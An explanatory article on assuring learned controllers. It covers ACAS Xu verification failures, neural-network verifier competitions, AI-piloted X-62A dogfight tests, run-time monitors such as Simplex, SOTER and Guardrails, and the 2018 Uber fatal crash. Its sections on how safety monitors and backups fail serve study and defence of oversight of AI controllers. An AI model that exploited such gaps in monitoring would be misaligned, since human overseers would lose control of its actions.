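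The property about an approaching intruder also covers a very narrow situation, in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at over 950 feet per second (about 1,050 kilometres per hour). At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and a near mid-air collision is any pass within 500 feet. The proof shows that the network will not advise "clear of conflict", but by then a turn can't help. The advice that matters comes during the previous minute, and a proof about a single output does not cover it.

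### From correct advice to a safe flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They made favourable assumptions:

- the intruder flies straight at constant speed;
- the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once;
- the sensors make no errors.

A real system has to cope with turning intruder aircraft, noisy sensors and delays. But a system that fails even without these difficulties is not safe for all encounters.

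The researchers worked backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical separation was changing.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points, and kept the points at which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
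4. They repeated this one second at a time. If no earlier states remained, the group was safe. If the trail led back to more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where ACAS Xu begins to act, they had found an unsafe encounter in the rounded system.
5. They replayed that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer came too close, they made the grid finer and searched again.

This method only has to run the networks, so it works with any type of layer. The networks must have few inputs, though, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points.

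The search usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute. In one encounter, the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining. The table covered the same range, so it may have the same weakness, but they tested only the networks.

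Another encounter is more worrying because the system caused the near-collision. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from its path. The network then commanded a long right turn that brought the ownship back, and the two aircraft came within 254 feet of each other. The published starting positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight.

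A third failure probably came from how the controller represents angles. When an intruder directly behind the ownship moves slightly to one side, its bearing can jump from −180 to +180 degrees. In a 159-second encounter, the advice switched from weak left to strong right exactly when the bearing made this jump, a few seconds before the aircraft came too close. An engineer who checked only the network's weights could easily miss this, because the jump happens in the calculation that prepares the network's inputs.

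Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. None of the 3.7 million cases they checked led to a near-collision, and the proof took 32 minutes. Even the slowest of these speeds, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the result would be of little use for most drones.

The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. An engineer could remove this gap by building the same rounding into the aircraft's software, but the steering would be slightly worse. The controller would then behave like a large table again but need less storage. The researchers checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger circle between checks. They note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous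 time.

Earlier closed-loop proofs had covered less. Bak and Tran report that one group proved the safety of a simplified system related to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and a single fixed speed for each aircraft. That proof took 227 hours of processor time, while Bak and Tran's method needed about a minute for the larger networks at the same speeds. Other groups had verified the larger networks only for particular encounters.

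### Why millions of simulations missed the failures

Bak and Tran also ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. The batches averaged 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when the vertical separation was changing.

Nearly all of these near-collisions involved a very slow ownship. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, no ownship in a near-collision flew faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a near-collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second, and another at 964 feet per second with a changing vertical separation. Someone relying only on the simulations might have wrongly concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

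This is consistent with the earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, which estimated how often near-collisions would happen in a realistic mix of traffic, including sensor noise. An aviation authority needs that figure to compare two systems. But a system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. The backward search finds these cases, which the average doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show how common they are.

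The failures were also found in one early prototype, so they do not prove that the original table or any later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verification programs, which compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 programs, which faced 3,618 questions in total.

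| Networks in the 2026 competition | Weights | Inputs | Average time allowed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1.7 minutes |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 1.7 minutes |
| VGGNet16 classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The organisers set questions about each network in this table, but programs did not necessarily answer them all. The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a question is. When a question covers a tiny change to one image, most units may stay in the same case throughout. A question about every possible encounter can require a program to split cases many times, even in a small network. Reluplex failed to settle one such question about a single ACAS Xu network.

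The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate ranges for the network's outputs and splits the problem when those ranges are too wide. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A program written this way could contain unnoticed errors, but the scoring discourages wrong answers by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

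Rounding still causes difficulties nine years after Reluplex. A verifier and the software that runs the network can calculate slightly different outputs for the same input, so a counterexample very close to a limit may be valid in one program and not in the other. The organisers now use one fixed version of the software for checking, which makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these verdicts still depend on that software.

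Vision-language-action models are much harder to verify. Even the lower network in Xie and colleagues' waypoint controller has more than twice as many weights as VGGNet16, and a proof would have to track errors through every pass the network makes to refine a movement. The attention layers in these models also multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, so dividing each unit into two linear cases is no longer enough.

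Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that applying formal verification directly to such large models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend proving properties of the smaller components and interfaces around the model instead.

Engineers have already done this for hand-written robot software. In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) proved that a substantial part of a rover's lower layer could not deadlock, meaning that its components could not end up waiting for each other forever. The controller also enforces written safety rules, even if the programs above it contain bugs. For example, a rule that the rover must not move while drilling could hold whether an engineer or a neural network chose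 the command to move. But the rule covers only the actions it names, so it wouldn't stop the rover from drilling in the wrong place.

### Writing a property for a camera image

Faster verifiers would not make it easier to specify safety requirements for a network that takes images as input. As Zheng and colleagues point out, safety requirements concern objects and their positions in space, while the network receives pixels. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" means a bearing between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which an engineer can write as two inequalities. No similar range of pixel values means "a pedestrian is ahead". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and images of the same person in sunlight and in shadow may share hardly any of them.

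Researchers often prove only that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one photograph changes by a small amount, such as up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. If a pedestrian in the photograph moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat may change by 100 levels, and the proof no longer applies. A thousand such proofs cover only a thousand photographs and their near-copies, so they don't cover the next image from the camera.

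These proofs also assume that the original answer was right. If a network classifies a fallen tree as a shadow, proving that small changes don't affect its answer only shows that it makes this mistake consistently.

Engineers can avoid working with individual pixels by describing images with a few meaningful numbers. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses one network to generate camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with further inputs that vary the surroundings, and a second network to estimate the distance from those images. The combined system has only five inputs, so an engineer could check whether the estimate is correct across their whole range. But a proof would apply only to images the generator can produce, so it would not cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

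A designer can also assume a limit on the camera system's errors and prove the rest of the controller safe under that assumption. For example, the proof for a braking controller might require the camera system to place every obstacle within 3 metres of its true position. Testers then measure how often it does. If the error exceeds 3 metres in one image out of 1,000, a camera that takes ten images per second will break the assumption about 36 times an hour. The errors may also cluster, because glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

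Zheng and colleagues therefore want a perception component to output "unknown" when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. The controller could then slow the robot down instead of braking for an obstacle in the wrong place. This requires the component to detect that its estimate is unreliable, which is difficult to prove for a camera image.

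## Learned pilots in the X-62A fighter, with automatic limits and a human on board

In December 2022, DARPA began flying neural networks in a real jet under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In a dogfight, such a network commands the aircraft many times a second against an opponent. Even the ACAS Xu networks, which had only five inputs and chose among five advisories, steered simulated aircraft into near-collisions. DARPA had no proof that its networks were safe, so it relied on limits outside them and on pilots in the cockpit who could switch them off.

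### A learned selector above three learned pilots

ACE began in a simulator with the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that each flew an F-16 in one-on-one fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN, which came second.

PHANG-MAN has two learned layers. The lower layer contains three policies, each of which can set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second.

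| Policy | What its training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Staying behind the opponent, who can then do little about it |
| Aggressive shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any side, with more reward for close shots |
| Conservative shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any side, with equal reward at every distance |

The upper layer, the policy selector, picks one of the three policies ten times a second. The team trained each policy separately for up to a month and froze it, then trained the selector for up to a week. ANYmal's navigation policy also chose among frozen skills, but each skill handled only one kind of movement, while any of PHANG-MAN's policies could fly a whole dogfight alone.

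The simulator counted damage, without any program firing a gun, whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead and inside a 2-degree cone. The cone is only about 100 feet wide at 3,000 feet.

Before submitting this version, the team tested it in 300 fights against an early version of PHANG-MAN and against the two shooter policies flying alone. It won 191 and lost 57. Its clear lead over both shooters is good evidence that the selector helped. At the final event it beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. With 95% confidence, five wins in five fights show only that its win rate against that pilot was above 55%. The simulator gave the program the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, which a real aircraft's sensors can't provide.

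An engineer can log which policy the selector picked at each moment. The label "aggressive shooter" roughly describes the aircraft's goal, but a pilot in the other jet couldn't use it to predict which way the aircraft will turn.

A program also lost if it flew below 1,000 feet. PHANG-MAN had no hard rule against this, only a training penalty that rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to nearly its maximum at 1,200. Pope and colleagues had to include the penalty in the selector's training too, because switching among policies that each avoided the ground could still bring the aircraft too low.

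The submitted version never went below the limit in its 300 test fights. As with the delivery cart's 300 forks, this is evidence for a failure rate under about 1%. That is fine for a simulator, but no air force would accept a 1% chance of flying into the ground in each practice fight.

### Frozen weights on different hardware

PHANG-MAN's frozen networks didn't always behave the same way. When Pope and colleagues moved them to a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 commands a second, these differences built up, and some fights ended with a different winner. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently but did not confirm it.

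To fix this, the team truncated every command to two decimal places and retrained the networks with the truncated commands. If one processor outputs 0.437281 and the other 0.437282, both now send 0.43. But 0.439999 and 0.440000 become 0.43 and 0.44, so a tiny difference occasionally becomes a much larger one. With outputs a millionth apart and steps of a hundredth, this should happen about once in 10,000 values. A five-minute fight uses 60,000 values (four controls, 50 times a second), so it should still produce about six mismatches. Engineers who want to rely on a test of frozen weights should run it on the processor that will fly.

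### Twenty-one flights between December 2022 and September 2023

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses to test flight control software. Learned agents first flew it in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The project made 21 test flights up to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

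That September, an agent fought a human-piloted F-16 for the first time. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Aerospace America reports that the Air Force and DARPA would not disclose how often the agents won.

Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that they retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. According to Aerospace America, they sometimes loaded new software while the jet was taxiing or airborne, and swapped in agents from different contractors. PHANG-MAN shows how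 one can build such an agent, but the agents that flew may therefore differ a lot from it.

The safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, and Kohler states that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about any one agent. Even 21 flights with identical software and no takeovers would only show, with 95% confidence, that the takeover rate is below about 13% per flight, and the actual flights tested many different versions. The statement also covers only the dogfights, and Kohler does not report how often an automatic limit stopped an agent before a pilot needed to.

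Breaking Defense (2024) reports a claim in a DARPA video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. According to the Pentagon's programme update, quoted by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested the agents to respect the aircraft's flight limits, collision avoidance with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. Both accounts come from the organisations that ran the programme. The number of breaches per flight and the number of close calls would be much more useful to an outsider.

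The flights were still easier than combat. The X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent must have received the other jet's position another way, probably by radio, so the flights tested its flying much more than its perception. They did test it in real air with a real airframe. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called such flights critical for checking how much live flight differs from the simulator.

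### The layers around the agent

An agent in the X-62A moves the control surfaces indirectly, through the layers below it. In 2024 tests of another program, a Lockheed Martin module passed the aircraft's state to the program and converted the program's commands for the lower layers, which calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. These layers existed before the learned agents, and engineers can test them without an agent.

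The Air Current reports that a separate system of "safety trips" monitors over 200 limits on the aircraft, and that this system was proven in the late 1990s and stayed unchanged when the jet received new computers for machine learning in 2022. Such a trip typically disengages the experimental software and gives the safety pilot control.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting the team fly an updated agent within hours without airworthiness problems. The evidence for the trips remained valid after each update, even though the agent's own earlier test results were out of date.

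Collision avoidance is harder to place outside the agent because it also depends on another aircraft. The Pentagon's update describes training agents to avoid collisions, which, like PHANG-MAN's altitude penalty, makes a collision less likely without ruling it out. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a more cautious design for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers a wingman into formation with a crewed jet. A separate monitor tracks both aircraft and the network's output, and intervenes to prevent a collision or keep the wingman inside a boundary. Safety trips and a human pilot back up the monitor.

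### Handing over while there is still room to stop

A monitor that overrides an unproven controller in time is an example of run-time assurance. Many versions follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but has no proof of safety;
- a trusted backup, which is usually slower or more cautious, and which engineers have shown to keep the robot safe;
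- a monitor, which checks the robot's state at regular intervals;
- a switching rule, which determines when the monitor must hand control to the backup.

Suppose a learned policy drives a ground robot at 2 metres per second. The backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. At speed v and deceleration a, the robot needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4/4 = 1.0 metre. It also travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres between checks. The switching distance is therefore

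d = v²/(2a) + vΔ = 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres

where Δ is the time between checks. If a check finds the robot at 1.21 metres, the policy can keep control, because the robot will be at 1.01 metres at the next check and can still stop with a centimetre to spare. At 1.19 metres the monitor has to brake at once. If it waited, the robot would be at 0.99 metres and would hit the obstacle.

The rule is very attractive because it needs no proof about the policy, and even small networks are difficult to verify. The engineer only has to know the worst thing the policy can command. The switching distance of 1.2 metres assumes that the robot can't exceed 2 metres per second. If the policy could accelerate the robot at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, the robot would cover 0.21 metres and reach 2.2 metres per second, and would then need 1.21 metres to stop. The switching distance would rise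 to 1.42 metres.

Speed matters much more than the delay. At 4 metres per second the robot needs 4.4 metres, so a fast robot in a cluttered room may spend most of its time under the backup's control.

### SOTER's drones

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turns the Simplex architecture into a programming framework. An engineer supplies the untrusted controller, the backup and the safety condition, and the software generates the monitor. Every Δ seconds, the monitor checks whether any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. If so, the backup takes over.

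SOTER looks two periods ahead because the backup may have to wait for its turn to run after the monitor switches. For the ground robot, this would move the switching distance from 1.2 to 1.4 metres. The monitor returns control to the untrusted controller only when the robot reaches a safer region, from which no command could make it unsafe within the next two periods. This prevents control from switching back and forth at every check.

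The team used SOTER on a drone that patrolled a small city. With the standard flight controller, the drone flew a test course in 10 seconds on average, but it sometimes overshot its path during fast manoeuvres and hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the trusted backup controller, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between the two.

The researchers protected three parts of the drone's software with separate modules. One checked the path planner, which they had deliberately given bugs, and another checked the flight controller. The third landed the drone when the battery might not have enough charge after the next two periods to descend from the drone's maximum height.

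They then simulated 104 hours of patrols covering about 1,500 kilometres. The backups took control 109 times and avoided a potential failure, while the untrusted controllers still flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system had not run the backup soon enough.

If the 34 crashes are in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, as the description suggests, nearly one in four switches failed. The mathematical proof assumes that the backup runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, which is plausible, but they left testing this for later. They also assumed fixed obstacles in known positions and no wind.

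### Guardrails in the X-62A

An abrupt handover would be unpleasant in a fighter and could spoil a manoeuvre that was almost safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a gentler handover in the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot replaced the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits.

Their program, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started its backup manoeuvre now, a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin during that prediction is h. The program then mixes the two sets of commands:

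u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. (If h is negative, λ stays at 1.) Suppose the limit is an altitude ceiling, β is 0.005 per foot, the pilot pulls 3 g and the backup wants 1 g. With a margin of 1,000 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot gets almost exactly 3 g. At 200 feet the aircraft pulls about 2.3 g, at 50 feet about 1.4 g, and at the limit 1 g. The pilot feels growing resistance to the climb instead of a sudden loss of control.

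Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. The tests covered g-force, altitude, a boundary on the map, and combinations of these. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700, and the aircraft stayed between them.

The limit did not hold exactly in the g-force test. In the team's mathematical model, the g-force never overshoots the commanded value, so capping the command at 4 g guarantees at most 4 g. The real aircraft exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g, which the team attributes to the delay in its actuators. The excess hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but it shows that a limit proved for a model can fail slightly in the real aircraft. An engineer could set the cap at 3.5 g to allow for the overshoot.

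Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too, and the method does not depend on who issues the commands. But a learned agent might approach a limit in ways that no test pilot thought of, so a flight with one would be stronger evidence that Guardrails suits AI pilots.

### When the monitor has the wrong map

All these guarantees depend on the monitor having accurate positions for the robot and its surroundings. In the braking example, suppose the world model places every obstacle 0.3 metres too far away. The monitor switches when the calculated distance is 1.2 metres, but the true distance is 0.9 metres. In the worst case, the robot travels another 0.2 metres before braking, has only 0.7 metres left, and hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second.

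An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres can switch at 1.5 metres. Desai and colleagues assume such a bound on the error of the drone's state estimators.

A learned world model often has no such bound. If its classifier mistakes a fallen tree for a shadow, the monitor calculates that the ground is clear and lets the robot drive into the trunk at full speed, whatever the switching distance. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors and distribution shift affect any world model built from learned perception, even one with readable objects and positions. The untrusted controller probably uses the same map, so it makes the same mistake at the same moment, when an independent check is most needed.

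The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it was not trained on, and that its confidence score has the same blind spots. They work for a company that sells an alternative, but their argument is sound. A simple laser rangefinder connected directly to the monitor would also miss some obstacles, but usually not the ones the network misses.

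One advantage of the X-62A is that conventional instruments measure its altitude, speed and g-force, so an automatic trip can enforce limits on them without a learned world model. Those instruments can't be used to determine whether the aircraft ahead is an enemy.

### When the backup can't help

The backup also has to work from every state where the monitor might trigger it. On a wet floor, the ground robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 2.2 metres to stop instead of 1.2. With the old rule, it would reach the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. A walking robot halfway through a jump may have no safe way to stop.

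Guardrails deals with this by simulating the backup from the aircraft's present state before relying on it. The simulation treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. It also assumes the aircraft is upright when the turn begins, which makes the turn a sensible backup near a boundary but a poor one in a dogfight, where jets often roll past 90 degrees. The turn needs a lot of room as well. Its radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed and φ the bank angle, or about 2.4 kilometres at 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank.

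### When several monitors switch

A robot with several layers may need several monitors, and their backups can conflict. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes two small delivery robots with monitors for collisions, for leaving the permitted area and for low batteries. If a collision is possible, one robot waits until the other has finished. If a robot's battery is low, it drives to the charger. A robot can't do both at once, so the team ranked the monitors by hand and put collisions first. A robot that waits long enough could then run out of power, even though each backup works alone.

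One layer's backup can also depend on another layer switching to its own backup. Suppose the trusted flight controller can follow a path accurately only below 3 metres per second. If it takes over while the untrusted planner is still sending a path for 8 metres per second, the proof that it tracks accurately no longer applies. The planner has to switch to its slow backup at the same time. Desai and colleagues identify such coordinated switching as future work, and Shivakumar and colleagues still set the priorities by hand two years later. GURU applies the Simplex idea across a whole hierarchy by checking every consequential action against one set of hard limits. Using a single set avoids some conflicts, but someone still has to write limits that allow at least one safe action in every situation.

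### What a safety pilot can do in one second

If 1,200 miles per hour was the two jets' closing speed, they would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds. Suppose the agent had turned into the other jet's path at that distance. An immediate 9-g turn would have moved the X-62A about 57 metres sideways before the jets met. If the safety pilot had taken half a second to react, the distance would have been about 18 metres, even with no delay in the aircraft's response.

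A safety pilot at this range can't judge each of the agent's commands, but can decide whether to start an engagement, watch altitude and fuel, and break off when a trend looks likely to cause a problem several seconds later. ACE progressed gradually from defensive to nose-to-nose manoeuvres, which gave the pilots time to learn what the agents tended to do. Test pilots on short, carefully briefed flights are also close to the best human supervisors possible.

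"If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023, as DefenseScoop reports. He accepted that people could supervise the AI but thought they would lose the fight if they intervened. He compared a pilot's reaction time of a few tenths of a second with an AI's microsecond. That exaggerates the gap, since PHANG-MAN issued a command only every 20 milliseconds and an aircraft takes even longer to respond. But his main point still holds, because 20 milliseconds is over ten times faster than a person can react.

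### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander could exercise that judgment minutes earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon. Deciding in advance suits the speed of a dogfight better than approving each shot, but it makes it much more important that the agent follows those decisions. The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation.

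The directive is more specific about testing. It calls for rigorous verification and realistic tests to show that a weapon works as intended against adversaries who adapt, and for new tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, national-security guidance from June 2026 requires AI in the field to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

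ACE was a research programme, and its simulated combat did not have to meet the standard for a fielded weapon. Its agents would need much more work to meet that standard. Retraining an agent overnight and loading it on the taxiway is reasonable with safety trips and a pilot on board, but it leaves little time for the repeat tests that a fielded weapon needs. The flights against cooperative opponents also provide little evidence of how an agent would behave against someone who had studied its habits.

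### From one test aircraft to ordinary F-16s

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to a small fleet converted under the VENOM programme. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch.

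The switch keeps the simplest form of human authority from the X-62A. DARPA's announcement doesn't mention a set of safety trips like the X-62A's 200, although the kit may well include one. Without one, the pilot would have to catch fast errors that the X-62A caught automatically.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme will use the VENOM jets next, moving from dogfights to combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes AIR's agents as working with incomplete and uncertain information. Greater distance should give people more time to intervene, but the agent will depend much more on its estimate of where the other aircraft are. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat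 AI.

DARPA eventually wants human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. With nobody on board to flip the switch, a pilot in another jet would have to stop them by radio. An aircraft that lost the link would have only its automatic limits and backup.

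## Self-driving cars: Uber's 2018 crash and Waymo's fleet

The X-62A's automatic limits applied to quantities that ordinary instruments can measure, such as altitude and g-force. A self-driving car also has to avoid people, bicycles and buses, which it usually recognises with learned components. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her. Waymo now runs driverless taxis that have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

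### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was heading north at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) on a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software computed. The timings come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

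| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
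| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then held back its emergency response for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck her at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

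### How a changing label passed through fixed rules

The NTSB does not describe how Uber built its classifier, but developers normally train such components on labelled sensor data. The steps that followed look like rules that engineers wrote by hand:

- When an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions in predicting where it would go.
- It treated an unknown object as standing still, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.
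- It usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from measured movement, and only while the classifier kept labelling her a pedestrian.

An engineer could work out what each rule would do from an object's class and how long the object had kept it. But the system kept changing the pedestrian's class, and each time it did, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road.

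A simple calculation shows how much that evidence was worth. Suppose she walked at a steady 1.4 metres per second. She would have been 7.8 metres to the left of the collision point when the radar first detected her, and 5.9 metres to the left 1.4 seconds later. Those two positions give her sideways speed:

(7.8 − 5.9) / 1.4 ≈ 1.4 metres per second

At this speed, she would move 5.9 metres in the remaining 4.2 seconds, into the car's path. But at that point the software had just changed its classification of her, so it had only one usable position and no estimate of her speed. It predicted that she would stay where she was.

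Each of the rules makes some sense. Cars and bicycles move differently, so an engineer might well hesitate to apply one object's history to another. But the rules needed a stable label, and apparently nobody had made sure the system would be safe without one. Testing the predictor on correctly labelled objects would not have exposed the fault.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. In Uber's simulation of the same events, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. The result is plausible, but Uber ran the simulation itself and tested only the crash it had just studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations.

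### One second without emergency braking

Uber's software limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

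A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop when braking within these limits. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 50 metres from the point of collision, so a correct prediction would still have left enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds, it had only about 22 metres left. The following estimates assume braking starts at that moment and ignore mechanical delays.

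| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, without the one-second delay | About 35 mph |
| The same maximum, building up four times as fast | About 23 mph |
| The car's full braking power at once | Stops just short |

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the limit on how quickly braking force could increase was nearly as harmful. Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled that limit, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash.

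The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In some runs, slowing slightly was enough because it gave her time to walk clear. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

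Uber had therefore removed a backup that did not depend on its own unstable classifier. After the crash, Uber reinstated Volvo's system by changing the frequency of its own radar and agreeing with Volvo on which commands took priority.

### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber's design relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about a second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console. The software did not alert her when it suppressed braking, so the alarm came too late to be useful.

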